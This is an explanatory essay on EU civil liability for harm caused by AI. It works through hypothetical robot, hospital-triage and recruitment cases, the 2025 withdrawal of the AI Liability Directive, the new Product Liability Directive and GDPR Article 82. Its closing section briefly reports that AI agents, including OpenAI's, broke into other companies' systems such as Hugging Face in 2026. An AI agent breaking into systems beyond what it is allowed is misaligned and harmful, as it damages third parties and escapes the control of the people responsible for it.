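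A limit on compensation makes insurance easier to price, but insurers still have to estimate how likely a loss is. Suppose an insurer faces a maximum loss of €2 million and believes the yearly chance of such a loss is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is then between €200 and €2,000 a year. Insurers can narrow that range only by collecting claims data, which new systems lack. Parliament recognised the difficulty and asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies. It rejected a publicly financed EU fund to fill the gaps, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases.

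### A cleaning robot injures a traveller

Suppose a rail company uses a cleaning robot in a busy station. The robot turns sharply and knocks over a traveller, who breaks a hip and loses €60,000 in medical costs and earnings. The company chose a suitable model, monitored it and installed every update. Nobody can show a programming error.

| Approach | Who would pay | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
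| Negligence, as Chamberlain describes it | The rail company, if careless | Whether it should have seen the danger and cleaned at a quieter time |
| Parliament's 2020 resolution | The rail company, if the robot is on the high-risk list | The Commission's classification |
| Expert Group | The rail company or the backend operator | Which of them has more control over the risk |
| Wagner | The producer, if the robot is defective | Whether a safer design would have been worth its cost |
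| European Law Institute response, co-written by Borghetti | The producer, if the robot is defective | Whether there is a defect |
| Spindler's suggestion | The developer | Whether the robot caused the injury |

Under Parliament's draft, the robot would be a good candidate for the list because it moves among strangers in a public place. If the Commission had not listed it, the rail company could probably prove due care, and the traveller would have to seek compensation from the producer instead.

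Under Wagner's approach, a claim can succeed even if there was no programming error. The software may have worked exactly as intended and still have been less safe than it should have been, for example because it allowed sharp turns near people. But the traveller would need expert evidence to show this, and paying for it could easily use up much of the €60,000.

The traveller would fare best under the Expert Group's approach. It names cleaning robots as candidates for strict liability, so she would not have to prove anything about the software. The rail company could then seek reimbursement from the producer, and it is better placed than she is to argue about technical details such as the robot's sensors. She might still have to show who had more control over the robot, but when the company deploys and supervises it every day, that will usually be the company.

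Under existing national law, the outcome could depend on which country the station is in. According to Wagner, French law has something close to a general rule of strict liability for harm caused by physical things, which would include a robot. German law imposes strict liability only for particular dangers, such as cars, aircraft and major industrial installations. A traveller knocked down in Paris could therefore have a claim without proving fault, while one in Munich would probably need to prove negligence or a defect.

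The outcome changes again if the robot never touches her, but its camera wrongly identifies her as a thief and staff detain her in front of other passengers. She loses no money, so she would get nothing under Parliament's draft. Wagner would keep such harm out of product liability, at least for now, and leave it to national tort law. The Expert Group's test of weight and speed does not help her either, so she would usually have to prove that someone was at fault.

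## What did the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive change?

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives on liability for AI. One became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove fault-based claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. People harmed by an AI system now have to rely on product liability, national tort law or special laws such as those against discrimination.

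### How the proposal would have worked

The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. It did not include strict liability, so victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault under national law.

Article 3 would have let a court order the provider or operator of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, even before the victim had sued. The victim would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and show the court that the claim was plausible. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care.

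Article 4 contained a rebuttable presumption, meaning something a court accepts until the other side disproves it. The court would presume that the company's fault had led to the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

1. the company had broken a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage;
2. the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
3. the output had caused the damage.

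Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first. It feeds the system outdated records, contrary to the instructions, and the system ranks a woman having a heart attack as non-urgent. She would have to prove that the hospital used outdated records and that the low ranking delayed her treatment and injured her. The court would presume that the outdated records caused the low ranking, which she could hardly prove without access to the system. The hospital could rebut this presumption by rerunning the system with current records and getting the same ranking.

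For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), welcomes the help with evidence but warns that vague terms such as "excessive difficulty" would have worked against harmonisation. Courts in different countries could easily have interpreted them differently.

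### Was the proposal half-hearted?

In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker considered both proposals steps in the right direction but "half-hearted", because they relied mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions. He wanted a single regulation instead of two poorly coordinated directives. He also objected to using the AI Act's high-risk category for liability, since a system can pose a risk to society without posing the same risk to each individual.

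Hacker would impose strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI. Other systems cause some harm even when they work properly. A credit-scoring system, for example, has to turn some people down. For these, he would have courts presume a defect and causation but let the company disprove them.

This distinction is useful because strict liability for every rejection would make lenders compensate people they had good reason to refuse. But the same credit-scoring system can cause both kinds of harm, by rightly rejecting someone with large debts and by wrongly marking down everyone from an immigrant neighbourhood. Hacker partly addresses this by asking for liability rules that expressly cover discrimination.

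Mindy Duffourc's more basic objection, in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, is that the proposal did not say what fault means when AI causes harm. If the hospital had used the right records and followed every instruction, but the system still ranked the patient wrongly, perhaps nobody was at fault and the presumption would not have helped her. The AI Act fills part of this gap because courts can treat a breach of its duties as evidence of fault, but it does not help when everyone complied.

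### Why did the Commission withdraw it?

The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February 2025 in its annual work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, *AI liability directive*.

Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in Parliament, blamed the withdrawal on industry lobbying and told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had "caved" to large technology companies. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the withdrawal. Its reaction is consistent with Voss's explanation but does not prove that lobbying caused the decision.

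Another explanation is American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris on the day of the announcement. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The speech itself was probably not the cause, since the Commission would have prepared its work programme earlier.

The best-supported explanation for the withdrawal is the Commission's own. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). But the Commission gave up before Parliament and the Council had tried to negotiate a common text. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had wanted to continue, and Voss was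 not due to publish his draft report until June.

Parliament was divided as well. Shortly after the announcement, members of its Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on AI liability, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). By May, the same committee was calling the directive premature and unnecessary.

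On 3 December 2025, the Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to sue the Commission over the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reports that the centre-right was firmly against suing and that progressive members dropped the matter to protect their case in another lawsuit. Fewer members therefore supported the withdrawal than voted not to sue.

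### What can victims rely on now?

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will have to apply both for some years.

The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It has its own disclosure rules and presumptions of defect and causation. Someone injured by a defective robot therefore still gets much of the help with proof that the withdrawn proposal would have offered. The patient in the hospital example is worse off because the system worked as designed and the hospital misused it. She would have to bring a fault-based claim under national law, without the withdrawn proposal's presumption.

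The directive does not cover purely financial losses, violations of personality rights such as privacy, or damage to property used only for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not help those customers if they lost only money. Producers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

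National tort law covers much of the rest. Duffourc believes courts can adapt it to AI, and that harmonisation may work better if it grows out of national practice. A legal taskforce in England similarly found in July 2026 that existing law could generally deal with harm from AI, as the law firm Clyde & Co reports in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by the IAPP, says differences between national laws do not usually change the outcome much.

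Craddock's view is less convincing when the victim needs information about the system. Frattone notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret in 2014, while a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that an automated system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss writing in a personal capacity for CEPA, a think tank, argues that victims struggle because they cannot see logs or documentation. Proving a claim may cost more than it is worth, especially in cases of discrimination or damage to reputation. Duffourc's approach depends on courts hearing enough cases to develop the law, and high costs would keep many cases out of court.

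### Immaterial harm and Article 82 of the GDPR

Chamberlain predicts that immaterial harm could become the most common kind of harm from AI. She gives no figures, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses makes the prediction plausible. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Christine Wendehorst (2022) distinguishes safety risks, such as injury and property damage, from fundamental-rights risks, such as discrimination and manipulation. Almost everything on the Annex III list in the 2021 proposal posed fundamental-rights risks, with critical infrastructure the main exception. Wendehorst finds existing liability law poorly suited to fundamental-rights risks because it focuses on physical safety.

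In Sweden, victims can recover for immaterial harm only if a specific rule allows it. Chamberlain's model for such a rule is Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for material and immaterial damage caused by a breach of data protection law. She compared Article 82 with Parliament's presumed-fault rule for ordinary AI systems, but described Article 82 as "based on strict liability".

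That description was wrong. Wendehorst classifies Article 82 as liability for non-compliance, because the victim must show a breach of the GDPR as well as harm. The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the victim must prove damage as well as a breach, though the damage need not be serious. Later that year, it held in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* that Article 82 requires fault, which courts presume unless the organisation proves that it was not responsible. Chamberlain's comparison is closer than she realised, because Article 82 and Parliament's rule for ordinary systems both rely on presumed fault.

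A similar rule for AI would need clear duties for companies. Wendehorst thinks a company that uses a prohibited AI practice should pay for the harm it causes. She is more cautious about the duties for high-risk systems. A missing log, for example, does not itself violate anyone's rights, so she thinks it should shift the burden of proof but not make the company automatically liable.

She also shows why Parliament's draft was a poor model for immaterial harm. Under its strict liability rule, a weak candidate whom recruitment software fairly rejected could still claim lost earnings. The draft would also have excluded people who were treated unjustly but lost no money. Article 82 avoids both problems by requiring a breach but no financial loss.

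Some harms may not count as damage under any law. Li gives the example of a social media platform that uses AI to manipulate its users, who lose some autonomy, perhaps without noticing. A court is unlikely to treat that loss alone as damage. The AI Liability Directive would not have changed this, because it left the definition of damage to national law. Its withdrawal made immaterial harm harder to prove, but did not remove any right to compensation for it.

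### A job applicant rejected by a discriminatory system

Suppose a woman in Germany applies for a job that pays €4,000 a month. The employer's recruitment software scores her 38 out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 60. The provider trained the software mainly on men's CVs and never tested it for bias. She learns that men with less experience got interviews.

| What she needs | Withdrawn proposal | Present law |
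|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the software | Court-ordered disclosure by the employer and provider, if her claim is plausible | An explanation under the GDPR if the software effectively made the decision; otherwise whatever national procedure allows |
| Proof of discrimination by the employer | Discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof | The same |
| Proof that the provider's carelessness led to her low score | Presumption, if she meets the conditions | Proof under national law |
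| Compensation | National law | National law |

Under the withdrawn proposal, she would first have had to show that her claim was plausible. Li doubts that many victims could do this, because discrimination by software is hard to detect. The software might, for instance, mark down career breaks, which affects more women than men without mentioning sex. The men's interviews would help her show that her claim was plausible. If the disclosed records then showed that the provider had breached its duty to check the training data for bias, the court could presume that the breach had led to her low score.

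Her case would have been harder if a recruiter had seen the score before deciding. The proposal's recitals excluded damage caused by a human assessment when AI only gave advice. Frattone thinks courts could have overcome this exclusion with the EU Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling (2023). The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a rejection based largely on the software's score would not be a purely human assessment.

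The withdrawal makes little difference to her claim against the employer. Under EU discrimination law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Her difficulty is getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may take into account an employer's refusal to give any information.

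The GDPR gives her more, including the right to ask how an automated decision about her was made. The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court must weigh the interests involved. If the automated rejection breached the GDPR, she might also claim compensation under Article 82.

The withdrawal weakens her claim against the provider more. Under the new Product Liability Directive, discrimination alone is not grounds for compensation, and German discrimination law makes the employer liable, not the software provider. She would have to use general tort law and prove how the training data affected her score, without the disclosure or presumption in the withdrawn proposal. The AI Act's rules on training data will not help her yet either, since they do not apply to recruitment software until December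 2027.

German law limits the rejected applicant's compensation to three months' wages, or €12,000, only for non-financial harm and only if she would not have got the job anyway. Li's account leaves out these conditions. If she would have got the job, she can receive more, and she can also claim financial losses if the employer was at fault. She normally has to claim within two months of the rejection, which could be too short to discover that software discriminated against her. The withdrawn proposal would not have changed that time limit.

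### What the withdrawal means for each scholar's argument

Frattone argues that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, which would still have needed advice on 27 national tort laws under the proposal. Since the announcement, Rizzo and Hassan (2025), in *On the Distinction Between Tort-Based and Risk-Based AI Regulation*, have recommended strict liability for users of AI alongside risk regulation, and the 2025 study for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee has also favoured strict liability.

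Some scholars wrote before the withdrawal, so its consequences for their views have to be inferred from their arguments. Chamberlain mentioned the proposed directive only briefly and noted that it was not mainly about risk categories, so her main argument does not depend on it. The withdrawal even leaves a larger role for the traditional tort law she favours. But if immaterial harm becomes as common as she predicted, Swedish victims will need a specific rule that allows compensation, which the directive's rules on proof would not have given them.

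The withdrawal has little effect on what Wagner wanted, because the new Product Liability Directive does much of it. That directive is also consistent with the European Law Institute response that Borghetti co-wrote. Spindler's suggestion of liability without a defect is no closer to becoming law, but the withdrawn proposal would not have introduced it either.

The Expert Group lost more, because it wanted to make proof easier for victims and the new Product Liability Directive does this only for claims about defective products. Member states can still follow the group's advice on strict liability for operators. Supporters of Parliament's 2020 resolution also lost a future opportunity, because the withdrawn proposal would have required the Commission to review, after five years, whether operators of some AI systems should be strictly liable and insured.

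Hacker wanted more protection for victims than the two proposals offered, but the EU has kept only one of them. A single regulation is still possible, though the EU would have to start again.

### Calls for a new law in 2026

The debate resumed in 2026 after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

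On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Commission has not proposed a replacement for the withdrawn directive. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

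Virkkunen's answer is about preventing such attacks, not compensating the victims. Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the business whose systems the company's agents damaged. The new Product Liability Directive would not help that business either, because only individuals can claim under it. The business would have to prove fault under national law, which the withdrawn directive might have made easier.
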